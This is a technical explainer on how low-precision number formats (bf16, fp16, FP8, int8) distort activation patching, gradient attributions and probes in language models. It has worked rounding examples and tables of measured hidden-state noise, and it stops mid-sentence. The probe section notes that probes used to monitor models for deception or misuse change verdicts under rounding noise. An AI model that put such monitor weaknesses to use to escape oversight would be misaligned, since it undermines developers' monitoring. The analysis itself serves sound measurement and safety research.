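# How reduced numerical precision distorts gradient attributions and activation patching

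## Number formats, rounding, and the methods at issue

Several standard interpretability methods try to explain a neural network's output by measuring small numerical differences. A researcher replaces one internal value of a language model and records how much the output changes, or computes how steeply the output changes with each part of the input. Most large models run in 16-bit number formats that hold three or four significant decimal digits, and many run with weights of only 8 or 4 bits. At that precision, the rounding error can be as large as the difference being measured.

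### Floating-point formats

A floating-point number is scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, a group of exponent bits holds a power of two, and the fraction bits hold the digits that follow a leading 1:

$$x = (-1)^{s} \times 1.f \times 2^{e}$$

A floating-point format stores the number 20, for instance, as 1.25 × 2⁴. The exponent bits set the range of numbers the format can represent, and the fraction bits set how finely it divides the interval between consecutive powers of two. Single precision (fp32) has 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Half precision (fp16) has 5 and 10. Bfloat16 (bf16), developed at Google Brain, has 8 and 7, so it covers nearly the same range as fp32 with far fewer digits. Higham (2020) reports in *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?* that the motivation for bf16 was that neural networks depend much more on the size of the exponent than on the length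 of the fraction. That may be true of training and prediction, but methods that measure small differences depend on the digits that bf16 drops.

The spacing between neighbouring numbers doubles at every power of two. Between 16 and 32, bf16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so 20.1 becomes 20.125. In Higham's example, 65,280, 65,536 and 66,048 are consecutive bf16 numbers. Rounding to the nearest number makes an error of at most half the spacing. The unit roundoff is the largest such error relative to the number itself, and it equals 2⁻ᵖ for a format with *p* significant bits, including the leading 1. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) lists the ranges in the table below; the last three columns follow from the number of fraction bits.

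| Format | Exponent / fraction bits | Smallest normal number | Largest number | Unit roundoff | Spacing at 1 | Spacing at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 / 23 | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| TF32 | 8 / 10 | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.00098 | 0.0156 |
| fp16 | 5 / 10 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 65,504 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.00098 | 0.0156 |
| bf16 | 8 / 7 | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 0.0078 | 0.125 |
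| FP8 E4M3 | 4 / 3 | 0.0156 | 448 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 2 |

TF32 lowers the precision of multiplication while leaving the stored values in fp32. In this mode, NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs) since the Ampere generation can take fp32 inputs and use only the first 10 fraction bits of each. *Numerical accuracy* (2026), a documentation page for the neural-network library PyTorch, warns that multiplying a matrix by the identity may then return a different matrix. By default, PyTorch turns TF32 off for matrix multiplication and on for convolutions. All of a program's values can therefore be labeled float32 even when some of its products have no more digits of precision than fp16.

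E4M3 is an 8-bit format for weights and activations. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) defines it without infinities, which makes room for seven more magnitudes, from 256 to 448. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) describes a variant on AMD hardware with a maximum of 240.

### Overflow, underflow, cancellation and the order of addition

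Overflow happens when a result exceeds the largest finite number in the format. In fp16, 60,000 + 10,000 gives infinity, because the largest finite fp16 number is 65,504. In bf16 the same sum gives 69,632, which is finite but off by 368. An intermediate result can overflow even when the final result would fit. PyTorch's example is a vector with two entries of 10²⁰. Its length is about 1.4 × 10²⁰, which is within the range of fp32, but the fp32 computation returns infinity because the squared entries are 10⁴⁰. In E4M3, the result of overflow depends on the implementation. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats, stores 1,000 as 448, while a library common on Google's chips returns "not a number", and the standard permits both.

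Underflow is the loss of a result too small for the format. *Half Precision Arithmetic fp16 Versus bfloat16* (Higham, 2018) gives the smallest positive fp16 number as about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The product of 0.0001 and 0.0001 is 10⁻⁸, which rounds to zero. A hundred such products should add up to 10⁻⁶, which fp16 can represent, but if the hardware rounds each product to fp16 before adding, the total is zero. Gradients are often this small, so people who train in fp16 multiply the loss by a large constant before computing them. The fp16 matrix instructions on AMD's MI200 GPUs lose small numbers sooner, because they treat any input below the smallest normal number as zero.

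Cancellation is the rounding problem that most directly affects interpretability. If a language model assigns two candidate next words logits, or raw scores, of 20.30 and 20.20, their true difference is 0.10, but bf16 rounds both to 20.25 and the difference becomes 0. Logits of 20.32 and 20.18 round to 20.375 and 20.125, so a true difference of 0.14 becomes 0.25. The subtraction is exact in both cases, but it removes the leading digits that the two numbers share and leaves their rounding errors. Each error is about a quarter of a percent of the original logit, but together they are about as large as the true difference.

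The order of addition also affects the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bf16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just over half the spacing between bf16 values just above 1, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first, and then 0.0027, leaves the total at 1, because each small number is less than half the spacing and is rounded away. In fp32 the two orders agree for these numbers, but other sets of numbers can still give different results. A short script in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shuffles eight numbers whose exact sum is zero and gets 102 different totals, all tiny because Python adds in 64 bits.

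In a low-precision format, a long sum can stop growing. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … diverges, but Higham points out that it converges in floating-point arithmetic because the terms eventually become too small to change the running total. Readers who repeated the calculation in bf16 got 5.0625 at the 65th term, where the exact sum is 4.76.

Rounding differences can arise without randomness. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one bf16 matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. But the order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on the shape of the input, so a row of data processed alone can give a different result from the same row in a batch of 2,048. On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are using it. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) measures how far such reorderings shift the activations of real models.

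### One model, several formats

"The model runs in bf16" is ambiguous because the weights may be stored in one format and multiplied in another. Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast, which stores weights in bf16 and converts them to fp32 for all arithmetic. This removes most of the rounding from the computation, but it cannot restore digits lost when the weights were saved in bf16.

The hardware also has an accumulator, which sums the individual products in a matrix product. For fp16 and bf16 inputs, it usually has about the precision of fp32. However, PyTorch lets some GPUs reduce partial sums to 16 bits for speed, and it allows this by default for bf16. Manufacturers document little of the accumulator's behavior, so Khattak and Mikaitis inferred it by running specially built inputs on eleven NVIDIA GPUs. With 16-bit inputs, the V100 aligns products to 23 fraction bits, the A100 to 24, and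 the H100 and B200 to 25, and all of them truncate the remaining bits instead of rounding. With FP8 inputs, the H100's native unit keeps only 13 fraction bits, while the B200 keeps 25. On the V100, equal products can give different sums if their factors differ. Two terms of 2⁻²³ survive when the unit adds them to 1.5 × 1.5 but are lost when it adds them to 1 × 2.25.

Khattak and colleagues found that AMD's MI100 uses yet another method, adding fp16 products in groups of four without loss and rounding once per group. They conclude that no software setting can make small matrix products reproducible across devices. "Accumulates in fp32" is therefore a loose description, and two laboratories running the same weights and prompt on different devices may get slightly different values before doing any interpretability work.

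A bf16 model loses far more digits when it writes the accumulated result back to memory. Micikevicius and colleagues describe the usual practice, in which the matrix instruction produces an fp32 output and software converts it to the narrower format before writing it. This conversion removes sixteen fraction bits from a hidden state, the vector a model holds for one token (a word or piece of a word) at one layer, however precise the accumulation was. Interpretability tools save these vectors for later use. If a tool computes in fp32 and stores the results in bf16 to save memory, the stored vectors will differ from the ones the model used.

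Quantization is coarser still. In int8, the integer form, each weight becomes a whole number *q* between −127 and 127, and a group of weights shares a scale factor *s*, so that each weight is approximately *s* × *q*. If the largest weight in the group is 0.5, the grid has steps of about 0.004, but a single weight of 5 would widen every step to about 0.04. NF4, or 4-bit NormalFloat, has only sixteen levels. It places them closer together near zero, where most weights of a bell-shaped distribution lie, and gives each small block of weights (commonly 64) its own scale. Software usually converts NF4 weights back to 16 bits before multiplying. The loss of accuracy varies considerably between formats. When Micikevicius and colleagues quantized both the weights and the activations of a 126-million-parameter GPT-3 model, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 19.0 to 28.4 with int8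 but only to 19.4 with E4M3. Weight quantization introduces its error once, at conversion, and every later run repeats it, whereas rounding during arithmetic adds new errors for each input. A model with quantized weights is therefore best treated as a slightly different model.

### The example prompts and the methods

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, performs a task called indirect object identification. They explained it with 26 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses this pair of prompts for the task:

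- Clean: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", with the answer "Mary".
- Corrupted: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", with the answer "John".

The metric, the number to be explained, is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", so anything in the model that raises both logits equally cancels out. Nanda puts the total logit difference at about 3.

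Activation patching locates the internal values that carry the difference between the two prompts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. The researcher runs the clean prompt and saves its activations, such as a hidden state or the output of one attention head. A run on the corrupted prompt gives the metric to compare against. A further run on the corrupted prompt overwrites one activation *a* with its saved clean value. With *m* for the metric, the score is

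$$\Delta_{\text{patch}} = m(x_{\text{corr}} \mid a \leftarrow a_{\text{clean}}) - m(x_{\text{corr}})$$

Zhang and Nanda divide this by the difference in *m* between the clean and corrupted runs, so 1 means full recovery of the clean behaviour and 0 means no effect. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one.

Every patch costs a forward pass through the model, and there are many things to patch. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron positions for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching estimates all the scores together from the gradient of the metric:

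$$\Delta_{\text{attr}} = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}})^{\top} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{x_{\text{corr}}}$$

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate has a linearization error because it treats the metric as a linear function of the activation, which it isn't. Nanda found the approximation decent for small pieces, such as the output of one head, and bad for whole hidden states. The linearization error would remain even in exact arithmetic, so a disagreement between the two kinds of patching does not prove there is a rounding problem.

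Other methods attribute the output to the input. For a network *F* with input *x*, gradient times input gives the *i*-th entry the score

$$x_i \, \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

in the notation of *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023). The gradient alone describes the response to an infinitesimal nudge. Multiplying by the input turns it into an estimate of what the entry contributes compared with a baseline of zero, a distinction that *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) draws between local and global attribution. For text, *x* consists of the vectors that stand for the tokens, and the usual practice is to sum the scores within each vector.

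Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a simple case where a gradient at the input misleads. Let *F*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*). Between *x* = 0 and *x* = 2 the function rises from 0 to 1, but it is flat beyond 1, so the gradient at 2 is zero and so is the score. Their integrated gradients method averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline *x′* to the input:

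$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average slope is one half. Multiplying it by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the function. In general, the scores of all entries add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*), a property called completeness. A program approximates the integral with a finite sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues report using between 20 and 300 calls to the network.

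A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a trained dictionary that rewrites a hidden state *h* as a short list of active features, each of which ideally stands for something a person can recognize. In the basic version, feature *i* has the strength

$$f_i(h) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

with learned weights *w* and offset *b*, and a sum of learned directions, in proportion to these strengths, approximates *h*. Most features are exactly zero on any one hidden state. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) looks in such features for signs of the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong on indirect object identification, about one in five. The maximum in the formula matters for precision: a small error in *h* can switch on a feature that should be off, or the reverse, when the expression inside lies close to zero.

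### Why these methods are more exposed than prediction

With greedy decoding, a language model outputs the token with the largest logit, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that tiny numerical variations mostly don't change which token that is. They can change it when two candidates have nearly equal logits. Yuan and colleagues give an example from two bf16 runs on the same question. In one run "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%; in the other "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The probability of "know" had fallen by three percentage points. If "know" had started with a lead of thirty points, the same drop would not have affected the text. In the methods above, however, a change of this kind is itself the result.

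Suppose the logits of "Mary" and "John" are both near 20, with "Mary" higher by 3. Rounding them to bf16 moves each by at most 0.0625, so "Mary" remains well ahead. But patching a head responsible for two percent of that gap changes it by only 0.06, and a researcher has to measure this change by subtracting two metrics that both come from rounded logits. Gradients avoid that subtraction, but the backward pass computes them from long sums and products of rounded numbers. With no large gap to absorb them, the errors go directly into the score. Attribution patching then multiplies the gradient by the difference between two saved activations, which is also prone to cancellation.

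## Rounding error in hidden states during the forward pass

Gradient attributions and activation patching scores both depend on hidden states, which a model running in a 16-bit format rounds many times before it produces a logit.

### Where a transformer block rounds

In most recent models, each transformer block updates a hidden state *x* twice:

$$x \leftarrow x + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(x)), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{FF}(\text{Norm}(x))$$

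Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. FF, the feedforward network, works on each token separately and consists of large matrix products with a nonlinear function between them. The running sum *x* is the residual stream. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four precisions inside such a block: those of the inputs to matrix products, the accumulator, the nonlinear functions and the residual stream. Implementations usually keep the accumulator and the nonlinear functions in a wider format than the inputs.

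Normalization comes first, rescaling the vector so that later steps receive inputs of similar size. RMSNorm, the current standard, divides every entry by the vector's root mean square. This division leaves relative errors about the same, but writing the result in bf16 adds a new error of up to 0.4% to each entry. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which can cancel significant digits. Budzinskiy and colleagues show that when one entry is far larger than the others, LayerNorm's error depends on the size of the others, while RMSNorm is accurate for every input.

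Matrix products then turn the normalized vector into the queries, keys and values that attention uses. In Llama-3.1-8B, each entry of a query is a sum of 4,096 products. The accumulator works in roughly fp32, so most of the precision loss comes from rounding the inputs and outputs. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) traces differences between bf16 runs to the small number of fraction bits in the inputs. Its remedy for attention is to store each number as two 16-bit parts, a rounded value and a remainder.

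An attention head multiplies a query by the keys to get scores. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum to get the weights for adding up the values. The exponential turns an absolute error in a score into a relative one. Rounding a score near 20 to bf16 can change it by 0.0625, which changes its exponential by about 6%. According to PyTorch, a basic attention routine with 16-bit intermediate results can accumulate significant errors. By default, PyTorch's version of this routine now converts the inputs to fp32 and rounds only the final output.

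Finally, the block adds the result to the residual stream and rounds again. Suppose an entry of the stream is 20 and attention contributes 0.05. In bf16, values near 20 are spaced 0.125 apart, so the sum rounds back to 20. A contribution of 0.10 becomes 0.125. A model with 32 blocks performs this addition 64 times.

Each block also receives the errors of the blocks before it. If *E* is the error in the hidden state and *J* is the sublayer's matrix of slopes, then to first order

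$$E_{\text{new}} \approx (I + J)\,E + \text{new rounding error}$$

*Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) bounds the growth of an error at each step by 1 + ρ, where ρ is the largest factor by which *J* can stretch a vector. With ρ = 0.5, the bound would allow an error to grow about 430,000 times over 32 steps. The bound assumes that the error points in the worst possible direction at every step, so the error a real model accumulates has to be measured. The residual stream also tends to grow, and an error of fixed size matters less in a longer vector. Budzinskiy and colleagues conclude that stability depends on the size of the weights and the growth of the stream.

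### Batch size as a test of rounding

One way to measure rounding error in hidden states is to vary the batch size, which shouldn't affect the results but can change the order in which a GPU adds numbers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) traces this to the GPU's kernels (programs that each run a single operation, such as a matrix product), which split long sums differently depending on the batch size. Batch-invariant kernels for normalization, matrix products and attention fix this by splitting the sums the same way for every batch.

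Rounding error can also depend on whether the model uses a cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model needn't recompute them. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) notes that generating text with and without a cache is mathematically equivalent but adds numbers in different orders, and that an error in a cached vector affects every later token. Batching can change rounding too, so a researcher who runs a baseline prompt alone and its patched versions in a batch can introduce a rounding difference along with the patch.

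Khatri's *Same Probe, Different Numbers* uses batch size to measure rounding in three models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Khatri ran each one at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in fp32, fp16 and bf16. The inputs were 10,662 film-review sentences, 5,159 text messages and the 817 questions of the TruthfulQA benchmark. He saved hidden states after block 3 and at 50, 75 and 100 percent of the model's depth, for the last token of the prompt and for the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens. For two runs *a* and *b* on the same input, the relative change is

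$$\frac{\lVert x_a - x_b \rVert_2}{\lVert x_a \rVert_2}$$

that is, the length of the difference divided by the length of the hidden state. The medians for the last prompt token were:

| Difference between the two runs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, both fp32 | 0 | 0 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Batch size, both fp16 | 1.7 × 10⁻³ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | overflow |
| Batch size, both bf16 | 1.3 × 10⁻² | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 4.9 × 10⁻³ |
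| fp32 against fp16 | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | overflow |
| fp32 against bf16 | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 8.5 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 × 10⁻³ |

In bf16, changing only the batch size moves a hidden state by about one percent in the two larger models. The change is nearly eight times smaller in fp16, close to the factor of eight expected from fp16's three extra fraction bits. In both formats, a typical entry moves by two to four representable steps. *Relax* (2026) found almost the same ratio between bf16 and fp16 with different software. On Qwen3-4B, the average gap between the log-probabilities from a training program and a text-generation program fell from 0.0122 in bf16 to 0.0016 in fp16, a factor of 7.7.

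The zeros in the fp32 row depend on the GPU and kernels used. The fp32 versions of the two 8B models didn't fit on the L4 GPU that Khatri used for everything else, so he ran them on an A100, where the kernels evidently added in the same order at all three batch sizes. For those models, the last two rows of the table therefore compare different GPUs as well as different formats. Only the Gemma column compares formats on the same GPU, and there changing the batch size moved the hidden state slightly more than converting from fp32 to bf16 did.

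Two bf16 runs at different batch sizes differ from each other more than either differs from fp32, because each has its own rounding error. If the errors were independent, the difference between the runs would be about 1.4 times as large as the difference between either run and fp32. The measured ratios are between 1.1 and 1.3, which suggests that the runs share some of their error. Comparing runs at different batch sizes can't reveal this shared error, so two bf16 runs that agree may both be wrong in the same way.

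The noise hardly grew with depth. The median growth factor per block was 1.01, and deeper blocks were about 1.6 times noisier than block 3, with a range from 1.1 to 6.4. Increasing the batch size didn't cause a drift in one direction either. Hidden states at batch sizes 4 and 16 differed by about as much as those at 4 and 8, as expected from independent draws of noise. The noise was generally largest in the directions where the hidden states themselves varied most, so a method that uses the main directions of variation will pick it up. The noise also changed which hidden states were closest to one another. When only the batch size differed, the lists of ten nearest neighbours overlapped by 95% in bf16 and 99% in fp16.

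### From rounding to different text

Rounding changes a generated token only when the top two candidates are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) compares 32,640 next-token choices by Qwen2.5-0.5B in fp16 when each text is run alone and when it is run in a batch of 32. Sixty-two choices changed, all among the 1,405 in which the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart. Running each text alone a second time changed none of the choices.

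Once one generated token differs, the model predicts later tokens from different text. In Khatri's bf16 runs, changing the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs, and by the 20th token 25% of the pairs had different tokens. In fp16, the figures were 0.4% and 3.6%. In fp32, no token changed at any recorded position in any of the 5,610 comparisons per model.

Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, have more opportunities to diverge. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the MATH500 benchmark, outputs diverged on over 90% of problems in bf16, against 2.2% in fp32. The same model's accuracy on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve set-ups in bf16, 6 in fp16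 and zero in fp32. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9 points is about three problems, and the ordering of the two 16-bit formats isn't reliable. The Llama version of the model varied more in fp16 than in bf16. The advantage of fp32 is much clearer, though *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that fp32 makes outputs only statistically reproducible, because the order of addition can still vary.

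### Probes on noisy hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from a hidden state, for example whether a film review is positive. Developers use probes to monitor models for deception or misuse. Khatri trained 768 probes on film reviews and text messages, using logistic regression and two sizes of neural network. He trained each probe on hidden states from a single configuration and tested it on hidden states from the others.

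For the last prompt token, where both runs had read identical text, 0.076% of the verdicts changed between runs. This average includes the fp32 pairs, in which no verdict ever changed, and pairs that differed in format. When only the batch size changed, the results were:

| Format | First token changes | 20th token differs | Probe verdicts that change, prompt | Probe verdicts that change, 20th token |
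|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| fp16 | 0.36% | 3.6% | 0.018% | 0.63% |
| bf16 | 2.05% | 25.1% | 0.143% | 3.63% |

The increase at the 20th token comes almost entirely from differences in the generated text. Over all pairs of runs, 12.9% of verdicts changed where the generated tokens had diverged, against 0.15% where they matched. At the 20th token, 2.76% of verdicts changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points because the verdicts that became correct nearly balanced those that became incorrect.

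The results are reassuring for probes on prompts, but they carry over only partly to other interpretability methods. A probe with a clear boundary between two classes can give the same classification even when its input changes by one percent. The same bf16 noise changed the model's own choice among more than a hundred thousand tokens about fifteen times as often as it changed the probe's classification. A patching score has no decision boundary, so even small errors can change it. The probe tasks were also fairly easy, and the batch sizes were small for a commercial server. Probes for rare, harmful behaviour have to work closer to their boundaries, and Khatri expects them to be more sensitive to the noise.

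### Errors that vanish and errors that amplify

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, describe the forward pass very differently. They report that tiny errors either disappear or grow in an avalanche that begins in the early layers, and they call the behaviour chaotic. Their main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B in fp32. They add a perturbation of length ε to the input embeddings in a direction *v* and measure the change in the final hidden state *f* relative to it:

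$$D(\varepsilon, v) = \frac{\lVert f(x + \varepsilon v) - f(x) \rVert_2}{\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 0.1, the response depended on the direction, roughly as the model's slopes would predict. With ε = 10⁻¹⁰, it hardly depended on the direction, and the ratio became very large. As ε increased in tiny steps, the output usually stayed exactly the same from one step to the next and then jumped. For Llama on the AdvBench prompts, the median ratio for a step was zero and the mean was 3.8 million.

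For most entries, the steps were smaller than the gap between adjacent fp32 numbers. Near 0.01, that gap is about 10⁻⁹, so a change of 10⁻¹⁰ is usually lost to rounding. When the perturbation does push an entry to the next fp32 number, some later values round differently, which changes further roundings. The output then jumps by about the amount of the model's ordinary rounding noise. Even a small jump of 10⁻⁴, divided by a step of 10⁻¹⁰, gives a ratio of a million. The largest total change was between 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ in three of the four combinations of model and dataset, and 1.5 × 10⁻² in the fourth, Llama on TruthfulQA.

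This mostly reconciles the two studies. Islam and colleagues start with a difference far below the rounding noise and see it grow to that level. In Khatri's 16-bit runs, a new batch size disturbs the sums in every layer, so the difference starts at the noise level and has little room to grow. His first measurement also comes after block 3, when an early avalanche could already be over. He also divides by the norm of the hidden state, while Islam and colleagues report absolute changes, which can increase with depth just because the norm of the residual stream does. Gemma's fp32 result supports this reading. Reordered sums changed its hidden states by about 5 × 10⁻⁷, only a few times the rounding error of fp32, with no sign of growth by a factor of a million.

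This explanation is still an inference. A direct test would track one tiny perturbation through every block, including the first three, and divide its size by the norm of the hidden state at each block. The larger change for Llama on TruthfulQA also needs explaining. The gap between the top two logits moved noticeably during the sweep in that case, but stayed constant to four decimal places in the other three.

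For interpretability, rounding error is a practical danger when dividing a small output change by a small input change. Islam and colleagues estimated the model's sensitivity in one direction as more than 900 from a single measurement, when the correct value was 615. They then added random noise of size 10⁻⁹ to the inputs and averaged the outputs before taking the difference. The estimate fell to about 600 with ten samples and stayed there with a hundred. This method works when the rounding errors vary from sample to sample and cancel on average.

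### Overflow in Gemma 3

The eightfold advantage of fp16 applies only if the hidden states fit within its range. In Khatri's runs of Gemma-3-4B, the residual stream exceeded the fp16 maximum. The hidden states after block 3 were finite for the prompt, but every logit and every hidden state recorded at half depth or later was "not a number" (NaN). He excluded the model's fp16 results. Community reports attribute the overflow to the way Gemma scales its embeddings, combined with large weights after normalization.

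Unsloth's *Fine-tune & Run Gemma 3* (2025) found activations beyond the fp16 limit in Gemma 3 models from 1 to 27 billion parameters, though the same models run normally in bf16. The failure is easy to miss because the program may finish without an error message. When *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) tested three 12-billion-parameter models in fp16, all 1,444 log-probabilities were NaN, and a program that only recorded scores would have marked every answer wrong.

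Such large values usually occupy few positions. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* describes fp16 overflow as rare and limited to the same 0.1 to 1 percent of a hidden state's entries each time. But one infinite entry corrupts the whole vector, because normalization divides every entry by a quantity computed from all of them.

### Expert routing

Some models contain a step that can turn a small error into a large one. In a mixture-of-experts model, each block has many feedforward networks, called experts, and a router that scores them and uses only the top few for each token. If two experts are nearly tied for the last of these spots, a rounding error can change which one runs, so the hidden state receives a different network's output.

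Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often this happens in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with one program, SGLang, and passed the same text through another, Megatron. About 10% of the routers selected different experts, and 94% of the tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. The divergence between the two programs' token probabilities was 1.5 × 10⁻³, compared with 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ for Qwen3-8B, a dense model with no experts to choose from. When they made Megatron reuse SGLang's choices, the divergence fell to 7.5 × 10⁻⁴, so most of the extra disagreement came from routing. The two programs differ in more than batch size, so changing only the batch size in a single program would probably affect fewer than 10% of the routers.

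Near-ties between router logits are common. In two mixture-of-experts models, *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) found a median gap of 0.05 to 0.08 between the logits of the last expert selected and the first one rejected. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) shows the same mechanism during training. After the work was divided differently among devices, the first routing choices to flip were almost exactly those with the smallest gaps. Choices with larger gaps began to flip only later, when the weights had started to differ.

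In a model generating text in FP8, *FP8-RL* (2026) found that moving the router from FP8 to bf16 reduced the mismatch with the training program, but that moving it to fp32 helped little more. A likely reason is that much of the error is already in the hidden state when it reaches the router. *Special Cases*, a documentation page for the interpretability library TransformerLens, advises users of mixture-of-experts models to raise the precision of the whole model and to skip the library's usual rewriting of the weights. In its test of Mixtral in half precision, the logit errors had a standard deviation of about 0.002. This overall figure can hide much larger errors on the tokens that switched experts.

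### Biased rounding in attention

Averaging removes rounding errors only if they are as often positive as negative. Qiu and Yao (2026), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, found a case in which one sign was more common. They were investigating why GPT-2 models trained in bf16 with flash attention, a memory-saving way to compute attention, suddenly failed after several thousand steps. Computing the attention output in fp32 during the forward pass, while keeping everything else in bf16, prevented the failure.

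The bias starts when software subtracts the largest score from every score before exponentiating, to prevent overflow. This makes the largest unnormalized weight exactly 1. If two tokens tie for the largest score, their bf16 values enter the sum unchanged. In the paper's example, these values are −2.40625 and −2.296875, which add up to −4.703125, exactly halfway between the bf16 numbers −4.6875 and −4.71875. On its own, this sum would round to −4.6875 under the usual rule for ties. But the other tokens contribute about −0.0009, which pushes the sum just past halfway, so it rounds to −4.71875, an error of −0.015.

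When most of the values are negative, the small contributions tend to be negative too, and they make the halfway cases round in the same direction every time. Other sums have much smaller errors, which can't offset this bias. Each error is within the normal limit for bf16, but together they push the attention output steadily downward. Qiu and Yao removed the bias by subtracting a different constant whenever scores tied, so that no weight equalled 1. This doesn't change the result in exact arithmetic, but it kept the bf16 training of a small GPT-2 stable for 600,000 steps.

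They saw the problem on three kinds of hardware but studied only GPT-2 during training, so it isn't known how often it affects the hidden states of larger, finished models. Attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the attention in many models, make attention weights of 1 more likely. Comparing batch sizes, as Khatri did, would not reveal such a bias, because an error with the same sign and size in both runs cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Averaging many bf16 runs would not remove it. Detecting it requires a comparison with attention outputs computed in fp32.

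## Activation patching as a difference between two rounded outputs

An activation patching score is the output of one forward pass minus the output of another. The two outputs are usually close, so the score is prone to cancellation.

### The precision floor

Let *m*₀ be the exact metric on the corrupted prompt and *m*₁ the exact metric after one patch. The computer returns each with an error, so the measured effect is

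$$\hat\Delta = (m_1 + e_1) - (m_0 + e_0) = \Delta + (e_1 - e_0)$$

If neither error exceeds η, the measured effect can be wrong by up to 2η. This is the worst-case precision floor, and a measured effect below it could be due entirely to rounding. If the two errors vary independently with standard deviation σ, a typical error in the effect is 1.4σ, a more realistic floor. Neither floor depends on the size of the effect, so the smallest effects have the largest relative errors. Measuring how two patches interact takes more subtractions, so it has a higher floor.

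Rounding errors that are identical in both runs cancel, so the common control of applying a patch that changes nothing is a weak test of precision. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of instructions that backfire, checks that patching nothing reproduces the unpatched probability exactly. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) patches conversations with their own activations and gets an effect of zero. These controls catch bugs in the patching code and unintended differences in batch size or caching. But a deterministic bf16 program passes them as easily as an fp32 program, because it makes the same rounding errors in both runs. Once a patch changes an activation, later sums round differently and the errors no longer match.

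The errors also differ when the two runs come from different programs. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) found that bf16 reinforcement learning improved at first and then lost accuracy, but kept improving when the training and text-generation programs rounded in the same places. Bakshi (2025), in *Logit Divergence Between Models Differently Converted to torch.bfloat16*, loaded the small model SmolLM2-135M in two ways. All 273 weight tensors matched, but for the prompt "Gravity is" only 35% of the logits were equal, and the average difference was 0.076. He did not find the cause. A researcher who took the baseline from one copy and the patched run from the other would measure an "effect" of about that size even if the patch changed nothing.

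Researchers often divide the effect by the gap *G* between the clean and corrupted metrics. If the measured gap has an error *e*_G, then to first order

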